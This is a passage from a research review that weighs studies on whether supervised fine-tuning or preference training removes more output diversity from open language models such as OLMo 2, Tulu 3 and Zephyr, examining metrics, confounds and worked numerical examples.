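Length matching could change the sizes of the drops but probably not their direction, because diversity also fell at both stages when Khoriaty and colleagues scored the complete responses. They don't discuss how much of that decline came from SFT and how much from DPO, so SFT's share could still be smaller.

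### What changes when the comparison is with human stories

The choice of measure can change the ranking of training stages, as it did when Peeperkorn and colleagues scored one set of stories in several ways. The per-prompt scores declined gradually, while Recall and MAUVE fell much more at DPO than at SFT.

They chart and discuss the stage scores without giving percentages, so we can't calculate exact shares as we can from Khoriaty and colleagues' scores. Their caption for the per-prompt charts describes "an increasing decline in diversity with each step", which could mean that the total loss keeps growing or that each stage removes more than the one before. The second reading can't be true of the whole sequence, because they also found that RLVR had little effect.

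Recall can fall suddenly even when a model narrows at a steady rate. Suppose human stories are spread evenly between 8 and 10 units from the centre of the model's stories, and Recall is the share of them within the model's reach. The base model reaches 11 units, the SFT model 9.8 and the DPO model 8.6. Each stage shortens the reach by 1.2 units, but Recall falls from 100% to 90% and then to 30%. A sharp fall like this is plausible because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, where many texts tend to lie at similar distances from the centre. SFT may have narrowed the model almost to the point where Recall starts to fall, so that the losses began to show at DPO.

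A shared change in style could also make the two kinds of measure disagree. If DPO gave every story the same polished tone, the stories might differ from each other about as much as before while all moving away from some kinds of human writing. Recall and MAUVE would then fall more than the per-prompt scores. The finished models' high Precision suggests that their stories didn't leave the range of human writing altogether, though they could have moved into one part of it.

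Shared style affects Khoriaty and colleagues' measure differently. The reader model predicts the tenth response after being given the first nine, so it can pick up their common format and tone as well as their content. If the nine share a layout, the tenth is easier to predict, even if its content is new. OLMo 2 learns to write like an assistant during SFT, so this could make SFT's effect on diversity look especially large on general instructions, where an assistant's format is more noticeable than in a story.

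### How the prompts affect the SFT drop

Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model no human-written openings or other help to stay on task. They excluded 50 of the 200 AlpacaEval prompts because at least one response was too short. They attribute this mainly to the base model, which hadn't learned to follow instructions. It probably went off task in some of the remaining responses too, which would enlarge the measured drop in diversity at SFT.

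Differences in sampling settings may have added to the disagreement. Peeperkorn and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens, which make up at most 5% of the probability at each step. Khoriaty and colleagues allowed every token, so a 100-token response could contain as many as five of these unlikely tokens on average. A single unlikely token can change the rest of a base model's response. Post-trained models usually give less probability to unlikely tokens, so the effect on them should be smaller.

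The human openings in the story experiment may have hidden some of the loss at SFT, because they kept the model from beginning every story the same way. Longer responses can also hide this loss. If an SFT model begins every answer with the same ten-token phrase, that phrase makes up 10% of a 100-token response but only 2% of a 500-token one.

The prompts, openings and response lengths could therefore reverse the ranking, but neither group varied them across all four checkpoints. Khoriaty and colleagues published all 12,000 of their responses, so another researcher could easily calculate Vendi Scores for them and see whether SFT still leads. Calculating recall would be harder because it requires a large set of human answers to the same prompts.

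### The branching factor

The choice of task doesn't explain the disagreement by itself, because another group found a larger drop at SFT when the same 7B checkpoints wrote stories. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2026), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens that a model keeps open at each step. If $H$ is the entropy of the whole response and $N$ is its length in tokens, the branching factor is

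$$B=\exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

A model that always gives four tokens equal probability has a branching factor of 4. If it does this at half the positions and has only one possible token at the others, the branching factor is 2. The minimum is 1, when only one token is possible at every position.

Calculating the entropy exactly would require summing over every possible response, so Yang and colleagues estimated it from 50 sampled responses per prompt. For short responses, they calculated the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position. For longer ones, they used the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which they prove approaches the average entropy as responses get longer. The estimates rise with the number of samples, because a small sample misses rare continuations. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the absolute values as lower bounds and trust comparisons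 between related models more.

They applied this to the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and 13B, but not to the RLVR checkpoints. The models continued 11 human-written story plots, sampling at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9.

| Model | Drop in branching factor at SFT | Drop at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

If the DPO figures are shares of DPO's input rather than of the base model, DPO removed 11.8% of the base model's branching factor at 7B and 21.8% at 13B. Under either reading, SFT removed more than DPO at 7B, and DPO removed more than SFT at 13B.

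The reversal at 13B is hard to explain by the training data, because Walsh and colleagues used the same number of SFT prompts from the same mix for both sizes, and preference sets of similar size and design. If the result is reliable, nearly the same recipe can reduce diversity most at different stages in models of different sizes. But the result comes from 11 plots and a single training run at each size, so it could also be due to chance. Yang and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and conclude that each stage's effect depends on the recipe and the scale.

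They also measured checkpoints from a separate post-training project, RLHFlow, again on stories. The branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 at SFT. Starting from the SFT checkpoint, DPO and PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF) each lowered it to 2.17. The branching factor can't go below 1. SFT removed 56% of the amount above 1, and DPO and PPO each removed 13% of what was left.

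Iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest outputs, avoided part of this further loss. Yang and colleagues suggest that fresh outputs expose the model to responses that a fixed preference set would miss, and they describe both DPO and PPO as offline methods. But PPO also trains on responses the current model has just generated, and it reduced output diversity as much as ordinary DPO did, so fresh outputs alone don't explain the difference.

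### Open choices and varied stories

The branching factor supports the SFT view for OLMo 2 7B, but only for choices between tokens. Yang and colleagues illustrate this limit with two hypothetical models. One splits its probability evenly between two near-synonyms whose continuations are almost identical, so it has a branching factor of 2 but writes nearly the same text each time. The other chooses one token 99% of the time and a second token 1% of the time, so its branching factor is only about 1.06, even though the second token leads to a completely different text.

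The second example is a less convincing case of high sample diversity. Two responses from that model would begin with different tokens only about 2% of the time, so the average distance between them would also be low. The first example is enough to show that the branching factor does not always track per-prompt diversity. Yang and colleagues found that the correlation between the branching factor and the number of distinct word sequences ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the model and the task.

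Because the branching factor is averaged over length, it can also fall while total entropy rises. A 200-token response with a branching factor of 1.5 has a total entropy of about 81 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), while a 400-token response with a branching factor of 1.3 has about 105. The second model has fewer options at each step but spreads its probability over a larger number of complete responses. If preference training makes a model's stories longer, the branching factor could fall even though the range of possible stories grows.

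Yang and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the human openings may matter. In Llama models, the gap between base and finished models was widest at the start of a response, where the branching factor could be about 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the finished one. The branching factor then usually fell as the response went on, even in base models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random ones, the branching factor jumped and then generally fell again, in both base and finished models.

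Yang and colleagues also tested the reverse, having a base model, Llama 3 70B, write most of each response while a smaller finished model supplied a word whenever the base model was unsure of the next token. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor dropped quickly. They take this as evidence that post-training uses stock words such as "Sure" to steer a model towards narrow paths that the base model already contains.

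If so, Peeperkorn and colleagues' human-written openings interfere with the part of a response where post-training matters most. The effect should be milder than with random text, because twenty tokens of human prose are much less strange. The Llama experiments also compared base models with finished ones, so they don't show whether SFT or DPO narrowed the openings.

### Internal representations and the effect of RLVR

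RLVR hardly changed the text that either group sampled from OLMo 2. Khoriaty and colleagues' scores declined slightly on AlpacaEval (p = 0.004) and NoveltyBench (p = 0.028). They didn't correct these exploratory tests for multiple comparisons, but the very small decline on AlpacaEval is probably real.

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) nevertheless write that RLVR reduces generation diversity. They took their stage-by-stage measurements of SFT, DPO and RLVR on Tülu 3.1 8B, which starts from Llama 3.1 rather than OLMo 2. They used OLMo 2 to study pretraining and to run some of their own SFT experiments on the 1B model.

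They were mainly studying the model's internal representations. As a model reads a text, it turns the text into a long vector, from which it predicts the next token. Li and colleagues collected these vectors for many texts and measured how many directions they spread over. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance that lies along direction $i$, their measure, RankMe, is

$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

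RankMe is 4 when four directions have equal variance, and about 1.2 when one has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each. The Vendi Score uses the same formula to compare finished responses to one prompt, while RankMe compares the model's internal representations of many texts.

RankMe rose throughout SFT and DPO and fell throughout RLVR. Li and colleagues call the rise "entropy-seeking" and the fall "compression-seeking", but the entropy here is that of the model's representations, not its output. A model could represent 10,000 prompts in 10,000 distinct ways and still give the same answer every time it received the same prompt. SFT and DPO can therefore expand the representations while making the text less varied, and a fall in RankMe during RLVR isn't evidence of less varied text.

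Li and colleagues' evidence about generation comes from mathematics. They tested checkpoints from the RLVR stage on AMC-23, a competition benchmark, and estimated Pass@k from 512 attempts per problem. After 2,400 training steps, the RLVR model scored higher than the DPO model at Pass@16, but lower than both the DPO model and earlier RLVR checkpoints at Pass@256.

This pattern can arise if RLVR makes some solutions common and others very rare. Take two problems, and suppose training raises the chance of solving the first while lowering the already small chance of solving the second:

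| | Problem A, chance per attempt | Problem B, chance per attempt | Average Pass@16 | Average Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 5% | 1% | 35% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 50% | 0.1% | 51% | 61% |

With 256 attempts, the first model almost always finds at least one solution to Problem B, while the second usually doesn't. This change would be hard to detect with ten responses, because a response that appears 1% of the time has less than a 10% chance of being among them. Even in a large sample, that response would be in only about 2% of the pairs used to calculate a mean pairwise distance. RLVR could therefore remove many rare solutions without noticeably changing the scores that Khoriaty and colleagues or Peeperkorn and colleagues used.

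The results also depend on the task, since RLVR puts much less pressure on a model to change its stories than its solutions to mathematics problems. The KL penalty in OLMo 2's RLVR stage also discourages large changes of any kind. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning without this penalty raised average diversity in one lineage and lowered it in another.

The fall in Pass@256 may also have little to do with variety. Pass@k counts only correct answers, so a model that produced 256 different wrong solutions would score zero. The AMC-23 result shows that RLVR made some problems harder to solve with many attempts, but not whether the attempts became more alike. Li and colleagues are more cautious in the body of their paper, where they call the result "consistent with reduced solution diversity" and describe their findings as mainly correlational.

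The two sets of results would conflict only if RLVR also left the variety of OLMo 2's mathematical solutions unchanged, which neither Peeperkorn and colleagues nor Khoriaty and colleagues tested. One could test this directly by sampling several hundred solutions per problem from the DPO and RLVR checkpoints and counting the different correct methods as well as the correct answers.

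## Whether the pattern holds in Llama 2, Zephyr and Tulu

The OLMo 2 results all come from one institute's models. Zephyr provides a check because it has a different developer and base model. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled Zephyr at each stage and concluded that DPO causes the narrowing.

### Zephyr on factual questions

Liu studies how to detect when a model is unsure. Some methods ask the model a question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty. These methods fail when the model gives the same answer every time, whether or not it is correct, so Liu reports the single-cluster rate.

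The test used 10 short answers, sampled at temperature 1, to each of the first 200 questions in TruthfulQA. Liu also measured token entropy at each stage, in a separate run that always chose the model's most probable next token.

| Checkpoint | Single-cluster rate | Single-cluster questions | Mean clusters per question (maximum 10) | Token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Mistral 7B) | 0.0% | 0 of 200 | 9.28 | 1.175 |
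| SFT | 1.5% | 3 of 200 | 8.63 | 1.055 |
| DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8 of 200 | 8.01 | 0.776 |

The claim about DPO relies mainly on the single-cluster rate, which rose by 1.5 points (three questions) at SFT and another 2.5 points (a net five questions) at DPO. Suppose the first three questions remained single-cluster after DPO and five others became single-cluster. If each of those five had been equally likely to change in either direction, all five would have changed in the same direction about 6% of the time. The evidence is even weaker if some of the first three dropped out. Under the same assumption, chance would produce the full rise from zero to eight less than 1% of the time, but that rise doesn't show which stage caused it.

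Liu reports much smaller p-values, 0.002 for SFT and 0.0001 for DPO. A change on only three questions can't produce a p-value of 0.002, so these tests must be on the number of clusters, which can change on many more questions. SFT and DPO reduced that number by similar amounts, 0.65 and 0.62, or about 7% of the clusters present before each stage. Liu acknowledges that both stages reduced diversity significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that the experiment "localizes the cause to DPO, not SFT".

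The single-cluster rate can also rise faster at later stages when the model narrows steadily. Suppose a model's most likely answer to a question has a probability of 50% at the base stage, 60% after SFT and 70% after DPO. Ten samples will all give that answer 0.1%, 0.6% and 2.8% of the time, respectively. Each stage adds ten points to the answer's probability, but most of the rise in the rate comes at DPO.

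The cluster count has the opposite problem, because it is close to its ceiling of ten. A model choosing among 1,000 equally likely answers would give 9.96 different ones in ten samples on average. With 50 answers the average would be 9.15, and with 30 it would be 8.63. Going from 1,000 answers to 50 lowers the average by 0.8, and going from 50 to 30 lowers it by another 0.5. SFT could therefore have removed much more of Zephyr's variety than DPO did and still have lowered the cluster count by about the same amount.

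Token entropy is the best evidence in this family that DPO reduced diversity more than SFT did. SFT removed 10% of the base model's entropy and DPO removed 24%, or 26% of what was left after SFT. But token entropy measures diversity at the token level, and the argument about preference training concerns finished responses. Liu's explanation is that DPO collapses the variety of responses while preserving much of the uncertainty about individual tokens. The Zephyr figures don't show this. From the base model to the DPO model, token entropy fell by 34% and the cluster count by only 14%, although the ceiling makes that comparison rough.

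### Clusters based on spelling

Liu's main version of the single-cluster rate compares the spelling of answers, although the rate is meant to show whether they have the same meaning. It lists the pairs of adjacent characters in each answer, then divides the number of pairs that two answers share by the number that appear in either. Two answers join the same cluster if they score 0.4 or more, or if they are linked through a third answer. This method would group "It is safe to eat the seeds" with "It is not safe to eat the seeds", and it could separate answers that express the same meaning in different words.

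The single-cluster rate can depend heavily on whether answers are compared by spelling or by meaning. Mistral-7B-Instruct, another fine-tuned version of Zephyr's base model, had a rate of 1.0% on the 200 questions when Liu compared spelling. When Liu grouped its answers to 50 questions by embeddings, the rate was 78% with one embedding model and 92% with another. Liu scored the Zephyr and Tulu 3 sequences only by spelling, so their answers could have converged in meaning at SFT without affecting the scores.

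Answer length also affects the single-cluster rate, because longer answers leave more room for differences in wording. In a test of the finished Qwen3-14B model on 50 questions, the rate was 32% with a limit of 40 tokens, 10% with 100 and 8% with 200.

The procedure also seems to have varied between experiments. Raising the similarity threshold can only split clusters, so the single-cluster rate should fall as the threshold rises. Liu reports that on the full set of 790 questions it rose from 28% to 55% as the threshold went from 0.3 to 0.5. In another check, the answers to 63% of 30 questions put to Mistral-7B-Instruct formed one cluster at a threshold of 0.6, which is hard to reconcile with 1.0% of 200 questions at the looser threshold of 0.4. Comparisons between checkpoints in the same experiment are safer to rely on than the absolute rates.

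### Tulu 3 on the same questions

Liu repeated the experiment on Tulu 3 8B, sampling the base model, the SFT model and the final model, which had been trained with both DPO and RLVR.

| Checkpoint | Single-cluster rate | Mean clusters per question |
|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Finished (DPO and RLVR) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The 0.5% corresponds to one question. SFT lowered the average number of clusters by 0.44 (p = 0.00004), and the later stages raised it by 0.29 (p = 0.008). The finished model didn't differ significantly from the base model (p = 0.43). The p-value of 0.008 is for an increase in clusters, although Liu cites it as evidence that DPO drives the collapse in a second family. If anything, the results support the view that SFT drives it, though the total change is small and the measure may be responding to wording.

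DPO was not measured separately, so another possibility is that DPO narrowed the answers and RLVR widened them again. Liu reasonably infers from the contrast with Zephyr that the severity of the loss depends on the training recipe, but the contrast doesn't show that DPO was the cause in both cases.

Qwen3-14B shows by far the largest effect in Liu's stage and family comparisons. Its single-cluster rate rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the finished one, and its mean number of clusters fell from 9.26 to 3.58. Qwen's developers haven't published an SFT-only checkpoint, but Liu argues that DPO was probably the main cause because SFT alone never produced a rate above 1.5% in Zephyr or Tulu 3. The same reasoning would also rule out DPO, which added at most 2.5 points in those families. Changes of one to five questions in Zephyr and Tulu 3 can't explain an increase of 55 questions in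 Qwen3-14B.

### Tulu 3 in games that reward unpredictability

A TruthfulQA question often has one best answer, so some loss of variety there may be an improvement. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) chose tasks where predictable behaviour is a failure by definition. They tested the base, SFT, DPO and final Tulu 3 checkpoints at 8B and 70B.

In this version of hide-and-seek, the model picks a hiding place each round, and a program reads the model's next-token probabilities and searches the one place the model is most likely to choose. A model that chose at random would win about 86% of rounds, and a completely predictable one would win none. In rock-paper-scissors, the program plays whatever beats the model's most likely move, and a model that chose at random would break even.

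In the third task, the model is prompted to generate a sequence of ten random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The score is χ², which is higher when the frequencies of the 11 numbers are further from equal.

| Task | Size | Base | SFT | DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek, rounds won | 8B | 66.9% | 40.9% | 25.0% | 22.4% |
| | 70B | 75.5% | 53.1% | 34.9% | 33.2% |
| Rock-paper-scissors, wins minus losses (points) | 8B | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 |
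| | 70B | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 |
| Number sequences, χ² | 8B | 13.9 | 52.3 | 100.8 | 129.1 |
| | 70B | 29.2 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 18.3 |

The relative losses from SFT and DPO differed between the two games, even though the checkpoints were the same. In hide-and-seek, SFT lowered the 8B model's diversity by 26.0 points and DPO lowered it by 15.9, but each stage removed 39% of the diversity that remained when it began. At 70B, SFT again removed more points (22.4 against 18.2), but DPO removed a slightly larger share (34% against 30%). In rock-paper-scissors, DPO removed at least twice as much diversity as SFT at both sizes.

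One possible reason is that the base models were already quite predictable at rock-paper-scissors. They lost nearly half their rounds, whereas a random player would lose a third, so SFT had less unpredictability to remove. That doesn't explain why DPO then removed more unpredictability than SFT had.

RLVR also had a larger effect here than on OLMo 2's stories. At 8B it lowered the rock-paper-scissors score by 5.2 points, more than SFT did, and made the number sequences noticeably more uneven.

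West and Potts found that χ² is misleading for the 70B number sequences, where it seems to show post-training making a model more random. A sequence of ten random numbers from 0 to 10 contains about three repeats on average, and only about one in 650 such sequences has none. For every post-trained model, the most common number of repeats was zero. Avoiding repeats evens out the overall frequencies but makes each number easier to predict from the earlier ones. On the number of repeats, the base models came closest to true randomness, followed by SFT and then the other post-trained models.

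West and Potts also asked for single random numbers, collecting 1,500 valid answers from each model. The base models already had a mild preference for 7, and post-training made it much stronger. Among the post-trained models, the SFT models gave the least uneven answers. Raising the temperature of the 8B models until their token entropy at least matched the base model's didn't restore an even spread. They think the extra randomness mostly went into answers outside the permitted range.

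Unlike stories and open questions, each of these tasks has a short list of valid answers. In the number tasks, West and Potts discarded everything else, so a base model couldn't score well by rambling. This makes the SFT losses in hide-and-seek harder to explain as the removal of bad text. However, the base models received plain prompts, sometimes worded differently, while the others received a chat template.

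Together, the game results and Liu's results show that changes in output diversity depend heavily on the task. After SFT, Tulu 3 8B became far more predictable in hide-and-seek, but its TruthfulQA answers became slightly more varied in spelling.

### Simulated populations

Tulu 2 provides another sequence of checkpoints, starting from Llama 2. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, included its SFT and DPO checkpoints among five pairs of 7B models. They asked whether a language model can stand in for a group of people in psychological research. In a varied group, people disagree with one another, though each person is fairly consistent.

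They created simulated individuals by changing the prompt or raising the temperature. Some prompts described a person's race, gender, home town, age and occupation. Others began with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or a scrambled version of one.

In the colour task, 150 simulated individuals each chose a colour twice for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". For individual $s$, $\Delta E_{\text{internal}}$ is the perceived difference between that individual's two colours, and $\Delta E_{\text{population}}$ is the average difference from other individuals' colours. With $n$ individuals, the diversity score for a word is

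$$d_w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\frac{\left|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s)-\Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)\right|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If everyone always picks the same red for "tomato", both differences and the score are zero. If half the people always pick one colour and the other half always pick another, the internal difference is zero, the population difference is large and the score is high. Human participants averaged 15.82, and no model came near that.

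The score doesn't fully separate individual differences from randomness. Suppose every simulated individual chooses between the same two colours, 40 units apart, by tossing a coin. The individuals have identical tendencies, so the score should be zero. But each individual's two choices are either 0 or 40 units apart, while the population average is 20, so the formula gives 20/√2, or about 14, which is almost the human score. A preference-trained model could therefore score lower just because its choices have become less random.

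The concept task asked questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, using ten animals and ten US politicians. A statistical clustering model estimated the probability that the population held more than one version of each concept. For people, this was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Most language models scored far lower, even though two simulated individuals agreed no more often than two people did. The simulated individuals' answers varied but did not fall into consistent groups. Because the concept score measures such grouping, it can be low even when per-prompt diversity is high.

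Only some of the pairs can show the effect of a training stage:

| Models compared | Is one trained from the other? | Tasks with usable results | Diversity after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 and Tulu 2 DPO | Yes | Concepts | Generally lower |
| OpenChat and Starling | Yes, but OpenChat had already had reinforcement learning | Both | Similar or lower on colours, generally lower on concepts |
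| Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr | No, they are separate descendants of Mistral 7B | Both | Similar or lower on colours, generally lower on concepts |
| Gemma-Instruct and Zephyr-Gemma | No, they are separate descendants of Gemma 7B | Both | No consistent fall |
| Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat | Yes, with SFT and RLHF combined | None | Unknown |

Murthy and colleagues excluded a model from a task when at least 70% of its responses were invalid on average. This removed the Llama 2 base model from both tasks and the Tulu 2 SFT model from the colour task. Seven of the ten planned comparisons remain, and only three of those compare a model with the one it was trained from.

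In the Mistral pair, Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr are separate fine-tunes. Zephyr's developers started DPO from their own SFT model, trained on UltraChat, rather than from Mistral-Instruct. Any difference between the two could therefore come from SFT or DPO.

Across the pairs, preference training lowered the colour score by 0.495 and the probability of multiple concepts by 0.079, both with p < 0.001. The colour effect is small beside the human score of 15.82, but the drop of about eight percentage points in the concept score is more substantial. The remaining results include no base model, so they can't show how much diversity SFT had already removed. The Tulu 2 comparison is evidence only that DPO can reduce one kind of diversity further.

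### Llama 2 before and after chat training

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, got usable text from the Llama 2 base models by prompting them to continue a web page from its first ten words. They compared 4,000 continuations from each model with human web text. The chat models' text was closer to human writing than the base models' (higher Precision) but covered less of its range (lower Recall).

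They also asked the models for Wikipedia-style biographies, varying the number of examples in the prompt. The chat models' Recall was low with few examples, rose considerably as the number increased, and levelled off below the base models'. The chat models could therefore still produce part of the missing range when the prompt included examples of it.

With no SFT checkpoint between the two, these results can't show whether SFT or RLHF caused the loss.

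Vicuna, which another group made by training Llama 2 7B on a large instruction dataset without RLHF, provides weak evidence that RLHF reduces diversity. Le Bronnec and colleagues had several finished models respond to 50 creative requests and measured Recall, or how much of a reference model's output each one covered. With Llama 2 70B Chat as the reference, Vicuna had a Recall of 0.96 and Llama 2 7B Chat, which had RLHF, had 0.92. With Mistral-Instruct as the reference, the figures were 0.95 and 0.91. But Vicuna's instruction data differ from Meta's, and a comparison among finished models doesn't show how much diversity either lost relative to the base model.

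Tulu 2 could help to fill the gap, but Murthy and colleagues' exclusions leave only the last step of its sequence measured.

### The families side by side

The table lists the studies that sampled published checkpoints. Figures are percentages of the base model's score unless the table gives another unit. "Preference training" means DPO except where noted. The last column ranks the stages by how much diversity was lost in each.

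| Family | Study | Task and measure | Lost at SFT | Lost at preference training | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B 0724 and OLMo 2 7B | Peeperkorn and colleagues | Stories, Recall and MAUVE | Smaller drop | Steep drop | DPO |
| OLMo 2 7B | Khoriaty and colleagues | AlpacaEval, surprise-based score | 32% | 9% | SFT |
| OLMo 2 7B | Khoriaty and colleagues | NoveltyBench, surprise-based score | 23% | 12% | SFT |
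| OLMo 2 7B | Yang and colleagues | Stories, branching factor | 42% | 12% or 21% | SFT |
| OLMo 2 13B | Yang and colleagues | Stories, branching factor | 15% | 22% or 26% | DPO |
| RLHFlow | Yang and colleagues | Stories, branching factor | 42% | 4% (DPO or PPO) | SFT |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | Karouzos and colleagues | 15 tasks, mean pairwise distance | 62% | 4% | SFT |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Karouzos and colleagues | 15 tasks, mean pairwise distance | 38% over two rounds of SFT | 23% | SFT |
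| Tulu 3 70B | Zhang and colleagues | Poems, mean pairwise distance | 54% | 22% | SFT |
| Tulu 3 8B | Liu | TruthfulQA, cluster count | 5% | Gain of 3% (DPO and RLVR) | SFT |
| Tulu 3 8B | West and Potts | Hide-and-seek, rounds won | 39% | 24% | SFT |
| Tulu 3 70B | West and Potts | Hide-and-seek, rounds won | 30% | 24% | SFT |
| Tulu 3 8B | West and Potts | Rock-paper-scissors, wins minus losses | 3.8 points | 9.5 points | DPO |
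| Tulu 3 70B | West and Potts | Rock-paper-scissors, wins minus losses | 6.3 points | 12.7 points | DPO |
| Tulu 3 8B | West and Potts | Number sequences, χ² | Rise of 38 | Rise of 49 | DPO |
| Tulu 3 70B | West and Potts | Number sequences, χ² | None (fell by 7) | Rise of 1 | Neither |
| Zephyr 7B | Liu | TruthfulQA, cluster count | 7% | 7% | About equal |
| Zephyr 7B | Liu | TruthfulQA, single-cluster rate | 1.5 points | 2.5 points | DPO, by two questions |
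| Zephyr 7B | Liu | TruthfulQA, token entropy | 10% | 24% | DPO |
| Tulu 2 7B | Murthy and colleagues | Concept similarity, probability of multiple concepts | Not measured | Generally lower | Unknown |
| Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B | Le Bronnec and colleagues | Web text, Recall | One combined drop | One combined drop | Unknown |
| Qwen3-14B | Liu | TruthfulQA, cluster count | 61% over all of post-training | 61% over all of post-training | Unknown |

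Diversity falls at SFT in every row that separates the stages except the 70B number sequences, where the score is a poor measure of diversity. It falls further at preference training in nearly as many rows, and the clear exception is Tulu 3 on TruthfulQA.

The ranking of stages by diversity lost isn't consistent across models, and it also changes with the measure in OLMo 2 7B and with the game in Tulu 3. In both studies that report mean pairwise distance by stage, the average loss was larger at SFT. Several of the results with a larger loss at DPO concern token probabilities or one-word choices, but hide-and-seek is also a choice among a few options, and the drop in points was larger at SFT in that game.

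SFT removed more diversity in more rows than DPO did, but the rows aren't independent because the Allen Institute trained all the OLMo and Tulu models, often with related data. The only stage-by-stage evidence from other developers comes from RLHFlow, where SFT removed more, and Zephyr, where the stages tied or DPO removed more.

Zephyr also fits poorly with the view that narrow training data determine where diversity is lost. ChatGPT generated all of its SFT dialogues, while its preference data contain responses from many models. If Karouzos and colleagues are right, most of the loss should therefore come at SFT, as it did in Olmo 3 Think. Liu's measurements don't show this, but they count clusters based on spelling, and the count was near its ceiling, so they could easily have missed a large loss of diversity in meaning. Mean pairwise distances for Zephyr's three checkpoints would be a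 much fairer test, but nobody has reported them yet.

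## How much of the measured loss is error, format or length

SFT removed more diversity than preference training in most of these measurements, but it is also the first stage after the base model. Base models ramble, make mistakes and sometimes ignore the task, and measures that compare responses with one another count much of this as diversity. The stage that teaches the model to answer properly, usually SFT, then appears to remove diversity when it removes these faults.

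A small share of off-task responses can greatly inflate the measured loss of diversity. Suppose 20% of a base model's responses have nothing to do with the prompt or with each other, and the remaining 80% have an average pairwise distance of 0.3. About 36% of pairs contain at least one off-task response, and those pairs have a distance close to 1. The base model then scores 0.64 × 0.3 + 0.36 × 1, or about 0.55. If SFT stopped the off-task responses without changing the diversity of the rest, the score would fall to 0.3, an apparent loss of 46%. With 5% off-task responses, the apparent loss would still be about 19%.

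Two other things usually change at the same step. Responses get longer, and researchers switch from a plain prompt to a chat template.

### Answers that cover several views at once

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that the apparent loss of diversity is largely an improvement. They compared Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 7B Chat on two sets of questions that have several defensible answers. ConflictingQA has 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics, and LIMA-OE has 50 open requests for information or advice. Each model answered every question five times at temperature 0.5.

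They also tested the base model with URIAL, a fixed prompt with instructions and three example exchanges. The prompt makes a base model behave more like an assistant without training.

To measure similarity, Lake and colleagues reduced each answer to its set of distinct word stems. They divided the number of stems that two answers share by the number that appear in either answer, so a higher score means less lexical diversity. GPT-4 rated the answers for helpfulness.

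| Questions | Model | Similarity between answers | Average length | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictingQA | Base | 0.17 | 37 | 2.21 |
| | Base with URIAL | 0.23 | 203 | 4.00 |
| | Chat | 0.36 | 412 | 4.78 |
| LIMA-OE | Base | 0.11 | 149 | 3.08 |
| | Base with URIAL | 0.24 | 261 | 4.34 |
| | Chat | 0.34 | 552 | 4.94 |

The URIAL prompt alone produced about a third of the rise in similarity on ConflictingQA and more than half of it on LIMA-OE. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so a good part of the gap between base and chat models may come from whether the model has been shown what kind of text to write.

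Length probably inflates the similarity scores too. Suppose a topic has 100 relevant word stems and each answer uses a random selection of them. Two answers with 20 stems each will share about 4 of the 36 distinct stems they use between them, a similarity of 0.11. Two answers with 60 stems each will share about 36 of 84, a similarity of 0.43, although the selection is just as random. But length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to ConflictingQA had a higher similarity (0.45) than Llama 2 Chat's despite being less than a quarter as long.

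Lake and colleagues mainly argue that the longer answers more often present both sides of a question. GPT-4 sorted the ConflictingQA answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model presented both much more often, and its five answers to a question were more consistent. The paper describes this as a shift from *distributional pluralism*, where different samples express different views, to *Overton pluralism*, where a single answer sets out the range of reasonable views.

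For example, suppose there are five good arguments about a question. A base model might give a different one in each of five answers, while a chat model might give all five every time. The chat model's answers are far more alike, but someone who reads all five answers learns the same arguments from either model.

To check whether useful content disappears, Lake and colleagues compared each chat answer with five base-model answers to the same question. GPT-4 rated how fully the chat answer covered the content of each base answer, and how helpful the base answer was. On LIMA-OE, the chat answers tended to cover the content of helpful base answers, and the base answers they covered least tended to be unhelpful.

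This is good evidence that some of the lost variety had little value, but it depends on how GPT-4 rates helpfulness. A base model answer that defends an unusual position in two blunt sentences might get a low rating, and its loss would then count as the removal of a poor answer. Five samples are also unlikely to include views that appear only rarely in the base model's output.

The argument is strongest when one response can combine several answers. An essay on a controversial question can present both sides, but a story can't follow five different plots, and a player in hide-and-seek can't pick five places at once.

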